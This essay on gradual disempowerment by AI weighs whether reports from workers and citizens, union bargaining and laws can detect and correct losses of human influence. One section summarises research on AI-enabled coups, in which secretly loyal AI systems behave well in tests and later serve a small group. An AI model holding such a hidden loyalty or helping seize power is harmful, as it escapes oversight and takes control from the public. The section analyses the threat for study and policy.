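Most of what workers and campaigners have uncovered is serious but ordinary. Shipt's shoppers found a pay cut, Uber's drivers found longer waits between jobs, and residents learned who was searching their town's camera records. People have lost more power than this without any threat to humanity's future. In the United States, for example, the share of employees who belong to a union fell from about 20% in 1983 to about 10% in 2024, which changed working life a great deal. So a sceptic can accept everything that workers report and still doubt that it is an early sign of catastrophe.

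### What an argument for catastrophe has to add

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports the sceptic by setting a demanding standard. It counts three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. Permanently disempowered people may survive and even prosper, but they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it.

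By this standard, handing decisions to AI systems does not disempower people if they can still change the rules, replace the system or take the decisions back. Showing that a loss of control is permanent takes more than a long period without recovery. It also requires explaining why people have no realistic way to regain control. Claims that concentrated power is permanent require the same kind of explanation, and evidence for one step in the argument does not establish the rest.

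The paper gives no probabilities, so its standard shows what an argument needs and not how likely the outcome is. It does leave room for a catastrophe without a disaster, by splitting the chance of an existential outcome in two:

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

*E* is an existential outcome and *C* is a civilisation-scale disaster. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term, which covers existential outcomes that happen without such a disaster. Anyone who estimates AI risk only by imagining disasters sets that term to zero, perhaps without realising it.

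Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, separates three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact so that their combined effect is much worse than their sum, and the result will be a catastrophe. He argues only that each claim is plausible enough to investigate. He compares this to NASA studying how a space mission could plausibly go wrong without first proving that it will.

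Both standards are reasonable for different decisions. Plausibility is enough to justify watching for disempowerment, but a government would need a fuller argument to restrict a useful technology for this reason. Reports from affected people mostly support Bales's claim about harms, and provide much less evidence about interaction or catastrophe.

### From local erosion to irreversibility

An argument that gradual disempowerment ends in catastrophe must show that people lose influence locally, that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, that the usual means of correction fail, and that the loss becomes irreversible.

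| Link | What affected people can observe | What needs aggregate indicators | What needs modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local erosion | Lower rates, new monitoring, a manager who can no longer change a decision | How common these changes are, and whether labour's share of income is falling | What would have happened without AI |
| Reinforcement between systems | Single cases, such as an employer lobbying against rules that protect its staff | Trends in lobbying, market concentration and policy | Whether the effects grow or die out |
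| Failure of correction | Whether a particular strike, complaint or appeal changed anything | Success rates, and whether public opinion still affects policy | Whether correction would work if more people attempted it |
| Irreversibility | The closing of particular routes back, such as a skill that nobody in the office still has | How many such routes remain, and how fast they are closing | Whether any realistic route back would be left |

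Reinforcement is hard for the people affected to observe because a remedy can be part of it. Suppose a government starts licensing AI-written news to protect its citizens from manipulation. A reader could report both the flood of AI-written news and the new licences. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that such a government gains power over how citizens understand the world. Whether the reader is better off depends on how much influence citizens still have over the government, which she can't judge from her news feed.

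*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a path from generally capable AI through job displacement to people who cannot afford basic needs and lose their autonomy. Because people largely want capable AI, Chin expects most risk management to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. Workers and citizens know this stage best, which is a reason to involve them.

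Chin's historical comparison, the 2010 flash crash, is less encouraging. On 6 May, leading American share indices collapsed and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion, after trading algorithms reacted to one large sale and to one another. Automated trading had been spreading for years, yet a trader asked about it in April might have had few complaints. Because prices recovered so quickly, the crash shows how automated systems can suddenly reinforce one another, but it is not an example of irreversible loss.

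The four links also affect which reports are worth collecting. As an invented example, suppose local erosion is already certain and each of the three later links has a 50% chance of following from the ones before it. The whole chain then has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Another hundred reports of pay cuts would not change that estimate, but evidence about correction could change it a lot. If the chance that correction fails were 20%, the chain's chance would be 5%, and if it were 80%, the chain's chance would be 20%.

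### Whether strikes, appeals and votes still work

Affected people seem well placed to supply this evidence because they are the ones who strike, appeal, complain and vote. A claimant who challenges an automated benefits decision finds out whether an official will change it. In 2023, after Hollywood's writers had been on strike for 148 days, the studios agreed not to require them to use AI and to tell them when they were given AI-generated material. This showed more convincingly than any economic model could have that a strike could still win limits on AI, although it shows only that studios needed writers in 2023.

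A single failed appeal is hard to interpret, because the claimant may have had a weak case. Suppose a union logs 200 appeals before an automated system is introduced and 200 afterwards, and the success rate falls from 30% to 10%. No single member could have seen that pattern. The union would still need to check whether the new system had made appeals easier to file, leading more people to submit weak ones.

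Some failures are never visible. A union that expects to lose a strike usually doesn't call one, so its members have no defeat to report. This is partly why there was little protest in the mining valley Gaventa studied.

Votes are the hardest to judge. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with American policy on 1,779 questions and concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine-tenths of the questions, and that each group got its way on roughly half of the rest. Researchers with two decades of data disagree about whether votes influence policy, so a voter can hardly tell from her own ballot.

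Correction could also fail while seeming to improve. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Citizens can question a human official, but a review of an AI decision may rely on another AI. A claimant who gets a prompt, courteous and well-argued refusal might rate the new process above the old one.

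Affected people have the best evidence about whether their own workplace, or an agency they deal with, corrects its mistakes. They can't observe directly whether a whole society can still correct itself. Their experience becomes evidence on that question when somebody keeps consistent records, over several years, of many attempts to get mistakes corrected, including who responded, what reasons they gave, and whether anything changed.

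### Whether people would fight back

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become less able to get harms corrected once employers and governments no longer depend on them. A state with advanced surveillance may also be able to predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out most of what happens when technology disrupts a society, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the writers' strike. Jedlička adds that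 AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

He also expects people to divide into opposing sides. Those whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who have lost jobs or autonomy could oppose them. The American unions' split over data centres looks like a mild version of this.

Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their offence punishable by death, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also concedes that a suppressed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades, and that past luck may not hold when the technology may be more intelligent than the people resisting it. An automated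 army would make suppression easier.

But Kulveit and colleagues' account also has a gap. Employers and states would stop needing people gradually, so people could still exert pressure through strikes, taxes and votes during much of the change. If they resisted early, they would still have most of their leverage. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, and neither side has evidence that settles it.

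Public warnings are valuable for different reasons on the two accounts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a warning is most useful while people can still act on it, and an accurate one that comes late may be useless. On Jedlička's account, a warning can also be a self-defeating prophecy, because it mobilises people who then prevent the outcome. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which society's reaction to expected AI becomes strong enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it arrives.

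A warning that led people to prevent the harm it predicted would look like a false alarm afterwards. Scoring warnings by whether the predicted harm occurred will undercount the useful ones, so a poor record of predictions is slightly less damning than it seems. But this excuse is too convenient to accept without evidence that the warning changed what people did.

Warnings can also cause harm. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Similarly, if a union persuaded young people that translation has no future, fewer would train as translators, and agencies would have more reason to use machines. People can also mobilise against the wrong cause. Jedlička notes that who the public blames for layoffs matters more politically than whether AI caused them, and economists still disagree about how much AI or remote work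 has contributed to the decline in junior hiring.

### Fewer complaints as the losses grow

Some structural changes weaken the people who would report them. A worker who knows that her employer tracks union activity has a reason to keep quiet, and one whom a machine could replace next month has a stronger one. The number of complaints can then fall while the harm grows. Suppose an employer introduces monitoring and later replaces half its staff:

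| Stage | Staff | Share who notice a loss of influence | Share of those who report it | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| After monitoring | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| After half the staff leave | 500 | 20% | 10% | 10 |

The share of staff who notice a loss has doubled, but the employer receives a third as many reports. A labour inspector who saw only the complaints would conclude that conditions had improved. Managers might also take each remaining report less seriously, because they have less to fear from ten unhappy people whose work a machine can do.

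The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in 2013. Readers risked much less than employees do, but reading an article is different from reporting a grievance.

Monitoring could instead provoke complaints. Jedlička draws on reactance theory from psychology, according to which people try to restore a freedom when they feel someone is taking it away. Both responses could occur in one workplace, and reactance might be stronger among people who could easily find another job. The workers with the least power would then also speak up the least, and most answers to a voluntary survey would come from the others.

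Jedlička also cites the economist Timur Kuran, whose work may explain why revolutions surprise even the people who take part. When people hide their discontent, each underestimates how many others share it, and a small event can lead many of them to voice it at once. A sudden wave of complaints may therefore reveal a loss that began years earlier, and a quiet workforce may be close to revolt.

An inspector can partly get around the problem by interviewing former workers, who have less to lose. Records that exist whether or not anyone complains, such as pay slips and app logs, are even more reliable, as long as the company doesn't change what they contain.

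### Indicators that don't depend on complaints

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that would not require anyone to complain. The right-hand column below adds evidence that affected people could supply.

| Area | Indicators proposed by Kulveit and colleagues | What affected people could add |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share and AI's share of GDP; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; the scale of unsupervised AI spending; how wealth is divided between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Whether managers ever overrule the system |
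| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people create; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; changes in how culture passes between people; AI's ability to move people emotionally, persuade them and create ideologies | Whose advice they follow, and whom they no longer ask |
| State | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; how well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Whether an official could explain or change a decision |
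| Links between areas | Early signs of feedback loops; AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation; comparisons with earlier technological change | Cases where a company used its economic power to change the rules on its own staff |

Most of these figures do not yet exist, and some would be easy to distort. If a firm's managers sign every AI recommendation without reading it, the firm could truthfully record that people make all its decisions, but its clerks would know how little time the managers spend on each recommendation. The indicators and the testimony can therefore be used to check each other, since each tends to miss things the other shows.

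Nobody knows how large a change in any indicator would be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Until someone answers these questions, a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 55% would justify little more than a closer look.

### Crises that crowd out slow losses

Even good indicators are of little use if governments ignore them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow structural risks, and that AI systems built to capture attention will make this worse. In its account, each crisis uses up money and investigators, and analysts who could have forecast slower dangers move to emergency work or leave. Eventually the institution can no longer challenge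 what its AI systems recommend, while those systems keep applying the values that people wrote into them years earlier.

In Sahoo's simulation, the ability to contest decisions passes a point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as registers for challenging decisions. These numbers come from a model in a short workshop paper, not from observations, so they can't be used to estimate when any real government would reach that point.

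Other research supports the claim that attention is limited. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when other news, such as the Olympic Games, kept a disaster out of the headlines. If even natural disasters can be overlooked this way, a gradual decline in clerks' authority is unlikely to get much attention.

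Participation could help or hurt. Sahoo's examples of distracting crises include a visible employment crisis, which draws money away from preventing a wider economic collapse. A union that publicises a mass layoff may therefore draw attention away from a slower loss. But affected people can also make a slow loss newsworthy. It is easier to write a headline about an Uber driver receiving only half of a fare than about a change in labour's share of GDP.

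### When change outpaces surveys

Surveys of workers or the public often run once a year or less, and AI capabilities change faster than that. METR tracks how long a task leading models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute in May and Anthropic in June estimated doubling times closer to four months.

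Suppose a survey runs once a year and takes three months to publish. If a change begins at a random moment, the next survey is six months away on average, so the public learns of the change after about nine months. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, those tasks would by then be nearly five times as long. In the worst case, a delay of 15 months, they would be more than 13 times as long.

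The speed of AI progress matters here only to the extent that society changes at the same pace, and so far it hasn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on Danish pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. METR's measure covers mostly software tasks, and a firm may take years to reorganise around a new capability. Statistics can arrive as late as surveys, as the payroll evidence on young Americans did. Workers who pool records continuously could notice a change within weeks, which would be their main advantage if society began to change faster.

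### Seizures of power that only insiders could see

A deliberate seizure of power might not cause any harm that people could report in a survey beforehand. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group take over a state. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems openly or secretly loyal to the group could replace them. The leaders of an AI company or government project might also have sole use of the most capable models for planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

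Fewer participants also means fewer people who could give a warning. If a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If it needs five people, the chance is about 5%. Workers and citizens outside the group would not raise either figure. Bales sets such cases aside by assuming that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change is slow enough for people to engage with. The case for relying on affected people depends on similar assumptions.

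Chin compares a sudden loss of control to AI with the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. The coup also shows the limits of checking whether votes still work. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, and a Chilean who judged the health of democracy by that election would have been wrongly reassured six months before the coup. The comparison is weaker as an example of secrecy, because a tank regiment had attempted a coup that June and many Chileans expected another.

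Some preparations for an AI-enabled coup might be just as visible. Soldiers would notice automated units replacing their own, civil servants would notice the dismissal of officials who could refuse orders, and journalists could ask who commands the new systems. An AI system's secret loyalty would be harder to notice, because the system could obey its lawful commanders in every exercise until the day it was used against them. Detecting the loyalty beforehand would take someone who had helped train the model, or an auditor with access to it.

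## Whether participatory findings change decisions

An auditor who discovered a secret loyalty in a military AI system would still need someone with the authority to switch the system off. More ordinary findings also depend on people with the power to act on them. Shipt's shoppers found that many of them had taken a pay cut, but the company still kept its pay formula private. Uber's drivers got the company to disclose its average share of fares each week, but not its share of each fare. For this reason, some people value participation mainly for the power it gives participants, and much less for its findings.

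### What a discovery is worth without leverage

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If people detect a share *d* of harms, and somebody acts on a share *a* of those, the share prevented is at most *d* × *a*.

| | Harms detected (*d*) | Detected harms acted on (*a*) | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Twice as much detection | 80% | 10% | 8% |
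| Same detection, more leverage | 40% | 60% | 24% |

With these invented figures, perfect detection would prevent only 10% of harms if nobody gained more power to act. A union organiser might therefore prefer a right of refusal to a better survey.

Leverage can also prevent harms that nobody has detected. An employer who knows that the union can refuse a monitoring system may design a milder one, or never propose it. Leverage encourages detection too, because people who see complaints lead to changes have more reason to complain. The miners Gaventa studied, by contrast, stopped raising problems after years of defeat.

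But the value of leverage also depends on knowledge. A union that can veto a system but doesn't know what it does will use the veto badly, and the miners' own union had some power but didn't investigate. So the argument for leverage is strongest where people already know roughly what is wrong, as Shipt's shoppers did, and weakest where a loss is hard to notice.

### Participation-washing

Consultation without leverage can be worse than useless if it makes a decision look legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned machine-learning researchers against such "participation-washing". They counted much more as participation than workshops and focus groups, and divided it into three forms:

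- *Participation as work* includes labelling images, correcting a chatbot or solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots. It improves the product, often without consent or pay.
- *Participation as consultation* means short projects in which designers ask people for their views. The designers keep control of the project.
- *Participation as justice* means long partnerships in which people share in the benefits and help to decide what gets built.

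AI companies and governments usually mean consultation when they talk about participation. Sloane and colleagues took a warning from urban planning, where some cities made participation workshops a condition of approving a project. Experts can then hold "performative" workshops to obtain the permit and ignore what people tell them. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) notes that the three forms of participation resemble the "ladder of citizen participation" that the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein drew in 1969. Her ladder runs from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation, to citizen control.

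In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues quote Arnstein's view that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". They trace the problem to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs, making their own orders appear to have consent. They also warn that participation organised by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so the warning came mostly from people with experience inside such companies.

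In one of their cases, the participants could withhold data that companies wanted. In 2018 Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build speech-recognition tools. The community refused to give companies the data and set its own rules, under which any technology built from the recordings had to benefit Māori people directly.

Most consultations don't let participants question the project itself. Bondre, in an essay for the Technical University of Munich's ethics institute, describes research on job placement in Danish municipalities. Data scientists arrived planning to build algorithms that would profile unemployed people, but the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how their organisation worked. The data scientists would not have heard this if they had asked only how to improve the profiles. People looking for structural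 risks need this kind of observation.

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) want to give participation "teeth" through law and changes in who owns AI. They were partly answering the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who objected that participation takes time and money and may produce worse-informed decisions. He also doubted that AI creates the kind of new coercion that would justify this burden. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance or the courts, and that representatives could take part on everyone's behalf. Himmelreich's objection about the burden is harder to dismiss when nobody has to act on the results, because participants may then give up their time without changing any decision.

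### Participation inside AI companies

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI companies and three outside experts about participation in those companies, between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees liked the idea of participation, but few could describe a project they had run. The projects they described were usually consultations about a product's design or usability, often with experts instead of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in these companies was piecemeal and "confers no decision-making power to participants".

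One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Others said that projects were expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for them, and publishing the results might give away secrets. An interviewee who had brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI in general said the exercise lacked focus and the company found it of little use. This is discouraging for efforts to identify structural risks, which often appear only at this general level.

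Twelve interviews can't represent an industry, and three interviewees did not let the researchers quote them. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and many of the people who accepted already cared about participation. This bias strengthens the result, because people with that interest probably knew of more projects than their colleagues did.

Companies have since run larger exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, compared their views with its own written rules, and published which of the resulting proposals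 it had adopted and which it had not.

Public input has changed what some AI models say, though Groves and colleagues found little sign of this in 2022. These exercises dealt only with a chatbot's behaviour. Participants could ask for a politer or fairer assistant, but they had no vote on whether the company should sell it to employers to replace staff. Both companies were also free to ignore the input.

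### What the law lets people say, and who must answer

Several laws now give affected people a formal way to raise concerns about AI. They differ most in whether anyone has to reply.

| Channel | Who may speak | About what | Whether anyone must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | People whom a developer chooses to ask | A model's effects on people | No |
| EU AI Act: notice to workers | Nobody, since the duty is only to tell workers | High-risk AI used on them at work | No |
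| EU AI Act: fundamental rights assessment | People whom the organisation using the AI chooses to involve | Risks to rights from one use of a system | The organisation reports to an authority, but owes participants no reply |
| EU AI Act: complaints | Anyone | A suspected breach of the Act | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives | Automated monitoring and decisions | Yes, in writing and within two weeks for a decision about an individual |
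| German works councils | Elected employee representatives, with a paid expert | Planned AI and monitoring technology | Yes, and on monitoring a conciliation committee can impose a settlement |
| EU whistleblower law | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Yes, usually within three months |
| California's frontier AI law | Certain employees of AI developers | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law | Large developers must send monthly updates on anonymous internal reports |

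The code of practice comes closest to explicitly asking for participatory risk identification. Its safety chapter tells developers to gather information about each systemic risk with "methods such as" literature reviews, expert panels, incident databases, and "surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods". The participatory methods could examine effects on people, including vulnerable groups. But "such as" makes every item optional, so a developer could rely on literature reviews and expert panels without consulting any workers.

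The chapter also covers only providers of the most capable models, "not AI systems" (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025), so it does not cover a scheduling tool that another firm builds on such a model. The experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the law. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops in the drafting. The public therefore had a better formal opportunity to comment on the code than anyone has under it to comment on a model.

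The AI Act sets duties, which do not yet apply, for employers and other organisations that use "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems for hiring and managing staff. Under these duties, an employer "shall inform workers' representatives and the affected workers" before using such a system on them. The clause doesn't require the employer to ask what they think, though national law may.

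Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but most private employers won't. The Act's non-binding preamble adds that organisations doing these assessments "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the people affected. Bondre cites legal research that found no explicit duty to involve anyone, either in these assessments or under the Act's rules on risk management. Anyone may complain to a supervisory authority, but the complaint has to allege a breach, and the freelance translators whose rates had halved would have none to allege.

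The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through an app. EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. A driver who asks a platform to review a decision, such as suspending her account, must get a precise written reply within two weeks. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated monitoring or change it substantially, and must involve them in evaluating these systems at least every two years. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another, through the app or by similar means, whereas Shipt's shoppers had to find one another before they could pool information.

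The directive also bans platforms from using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a right such as joining a union. Amazon's Atlas made similar predictions for whole warehouses, which the ban doesn't cover because they aren't platforms.

German works councils have the most leverage of any group in the table. Since 2021, when a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, German law has treated outside expert help as necessary. Before that, a council had to show that it needed the expert, which employers could dispute. The employer pays, although the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee. Under an older right, employers also need the council's agreement to use technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. An employer who can't get that agreement must go to a conciliation committee, whose decision binds both sides.

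Even works councils' powers have gaps. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT through their own browser accounts without the council's consent, because the employer could not see what they did there. Works councils also cover fewer than half of private-sector employees, and each deals with only one employer. A council could therefore refuse a monitoring tool but have no say over a supplier on which the whole industry depends.

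Whistleblower laws help the people who are most likely to find hidden systems, but they mostly cover illegal acts. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and whoever receives the report must say within about three months what they have done about it. California's law, passed in 2025, also covers catastrophic dangers when no rule has been broken, and protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, arising from "a single incident", so gradual disempowerment would not qualify, however severe.

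### Incident databases record events

The words "single incident" point to a wider difficulty. Researchers and officials increasingly learn about AI harms from databases such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press reports. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. An entry therefore needs a specific event, someone affected, an approximate date and an AI system linked to the event. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot meets these requirements easily.

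Nobody was dismissed from the translating jobs that Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimated were missing, because employers never created them. The loss had no single date and many different programs contributed to it, so it does not fit a report of a single incident. Someone could report an agency for halving its rates, but that alone looks like an ordinary business decision. The pattern is visible only in how many agencies cut their rates and how long the cuts lasted.

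Adding up the entries doesn't solve this, because the total depends on how many journalists are looking and what they find interesting. If entries about workplace AI doubled in a year, the harm might have doubled, or newspapers might have hired more reporters to cover it. A database of events also omits the total number of decisions, so 40 recorded wrongful suspensions by delivery apps could be out of 400 decisions or 40 million.

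The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definitions many governments use, has tried to widen the category of AI incidents by including a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event, so a slow change could count. But someone still has to notice that the events form a series. A register compiled by asking the same workplaces the same questions every six months, such as who can overrule the scheduling system, would suit structural harms better than an incident database. Most entries would record no change, and those entries would supply the baseline that incident databases lack.

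### Safety representatives and unionised mines

Workplace safety is the best-measured case in which workers can both report a danger and act on it. Since 1978, British regulations have let recognised unions appoint safety representatives, who can inspect the workplace every three months, investigate complaints and require the employer to set up a safety committee.

Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl (1995) studied British manufacturing plants in a national survey from 1990. Plants with a joint safety committee whose employee members were all appointed by unions had roughly half the injury rate of plants where management alone decided on safety, with on average 5.7 fewer injuries a year per 1,000 workers.

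In a 2013 study of underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, the legal scholar Alison Morantz found that unionisation was associated with 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as broken bones and amputations, and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare. American miners' representatives may accompany government inspectors underground and can demand an immediate inspection when they believe there is a danger. Miners at non-union mines can also choose representatives, but they have no union to support them.

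Neither study was an experiment. A firm that accepts a union safety committee may be more careful in other ways, and unions may be most attractive where work is dangerous, which would hide some of their effect on safety. Earlier studies of American mines in the 1970s and 1980s had found no evidence that unions made them safer. The representatives could both spot a loose roof bolt and summon an inspector, so the results can't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of their power, and may not apply to participants who only fill in a questionnaire.

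Morantz found that unionised mines recorded more injuries in total, even though they had fewer deaths and serious injuries. Miners with a union were probably more willing to report minor injuries such as a sprained back. Judging by total reports alone would have made the union mines look more dangerous. Fenn and Ashby (2004) found a similar pattern in Britain, where workplaces with more union members and with safety committees reported more injuries and illness. If workers gain a channel for reporting that they have lost influence, reports should also rise at first, and an employer may cite the rise as evidence that the channel causes trouble.

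Morantz could get round this problem because some injuries are almost impossible to hide. A death in a mine is recorded and legally investigated, and researchers can divide the number of deaths by the hours worked. Lost influence leaves no such record. A clerk whose manager no longer asks her opinion may not know when this began, and the firm keeps no count of how often she was asked. The nearest equivalents are recorded outcomes, such as the share of appeals that succeed or the number of automated decisions that a manager reverses. These measure influence less well than injury counts measure safety, but a union and an employer could at least agree on how to count them.

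### Bargaining over AI

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026) argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that "unions enable them to win" protections. It points out that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement. The institute, an American think tank close to the labour movement, wrote the brief with the AFL-CIO's technology arm.

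American unions often negotiate severance pay or retraining after a technology has removed the jobs, which is called "effects bargaining". Common Dreams' *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence* argues for bargaining earlier, over how employers introduce AI, because employees know which information to request and which uses would devalue their work. The Norwegian data shop stewards of the 1970s had a similar right to bargain over how technology was introduced. Such a right makes early detection valuable, since a worker who foresees a problem can act before the employer has signed the contract.

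The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to pass the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. Among other things, the bill would ban mandatory meetings where employers present their views on unions, and add civil penalties for breaking labour law, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2021, but the Senate did not.

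The PRO Act would leave out sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers every employer in an industry. This may be the most important proposal for structural risks. If a union at one translation agency won a higher rate, other agencies could undercut that agency, and the union's members might lose their work, just as they might if a manager refused to cut rates. A minimum rate across the industry would stop agencies competing on pay for the same work, though it could not stop clients from using the software themselves. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) likewise argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough without sectoral bargaining.

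In August 2026, Illinois became the third state in two years to adopt a new bargaining model for rideshare drivers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026) proposes industry standard boards, which usually bring together workers, employers and officials to set minimum terms. One such board, California's fast-food council, began with a $20 minimum hourly wage in 2024.

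Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes a milder measure, consultation rights. Companies with 500 or more employees, which employ over half of American workers, would have to give notice before introducing AI that affects pay, hours or conditions. They could not introduce it until they had discussed it in good faith and issued a written final decision that considers workers' concerns. An employer could still go ahead over workers' objections, but it would have to give its reasons in writing, and journalists, courts or later negotiators could compare those reasons with what happened.

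### Bargaining over information

Striking gives freelancers less leverage. A translator who stops work may lose her clients, and in many countries competition law treats independent contractors who agree on a price as a cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, suggest that freelancers could bargain over the information that AI companies need.

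In a competitive market, the price of a good tends to fall to the cost of producing one more unit. Another copy of a text costs almost nothing to produce, so its price tends toward zero however much the text cost to write. Copyright, secrecy and plain difficulty have kept prices up. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to weaken these barriers, because it can extract what is useful from a text without copying it. The gains would then go to whoever has the computers and capital to exploit everyone's information, and large owners would grow larger by combining. They call the extreme case, in which very few actors or even one hold most financial and market power, a "capital singularity".

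One proposed remedy is for journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool rights to their data in trusted organisations, which would negotiate with AI companies over terms such as payment, limits on how the data may be used, and reporting requirements. Governments would need to make clear that these organisations do not break competition law. The reporting requirements matter most for identifying risks, because an organisation could insist on learning what its members' work had helped to build.

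A weakness of this strategy is that people may be unable to withhold their data. Companies have already trained models on much of the public internet, and losing one archive may make little difference to a model trained on thousands of similar ones. Vincent and colleagues accept that producers would have to stop companies from getting the same data elsewhere. The Māori speakers could refuse because nobody else held 300 hours of labelled speech in their language. Translators between English and Spanish have much less leverage, and people who hold recent or specialised material, such as this week's news or medical records, fall somewhere in between.

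### From one worker's report to a written answer

No single existing channel can detect a risk, check it and also has the leverage to change decisions, but most of these abilities exist somewhere. In an invented example of how they might work together, Marta handles claims for an insurer that now uses AI to recommend which claims to refuse. She thinks her supervisor has stopped overruling the AI.

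A union member fills in a form on how many refusals she challenged in the last three months and how many her supervisor reversed, with the same figures from a year ago, rather than on whether AI has taken away her influence. She challenged 20 last year and won six, but this year she challenged 18 and won none. The form also includes a question about whether her supervisor can still reverse a refusal, and she finds out that he now needs approval from head office.

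The union pools the same figures from 120 handlers at four insurers. In last year's quarter, supervisors reversed 28% of challenged refusals (420 of 1,500). In this year's, they reversed 9% (144 of 1,600). The rate fell at three of the four firms, all of which use the same supplier. The union removes names before it shares anything, since a firm could identify Marta from her figures.

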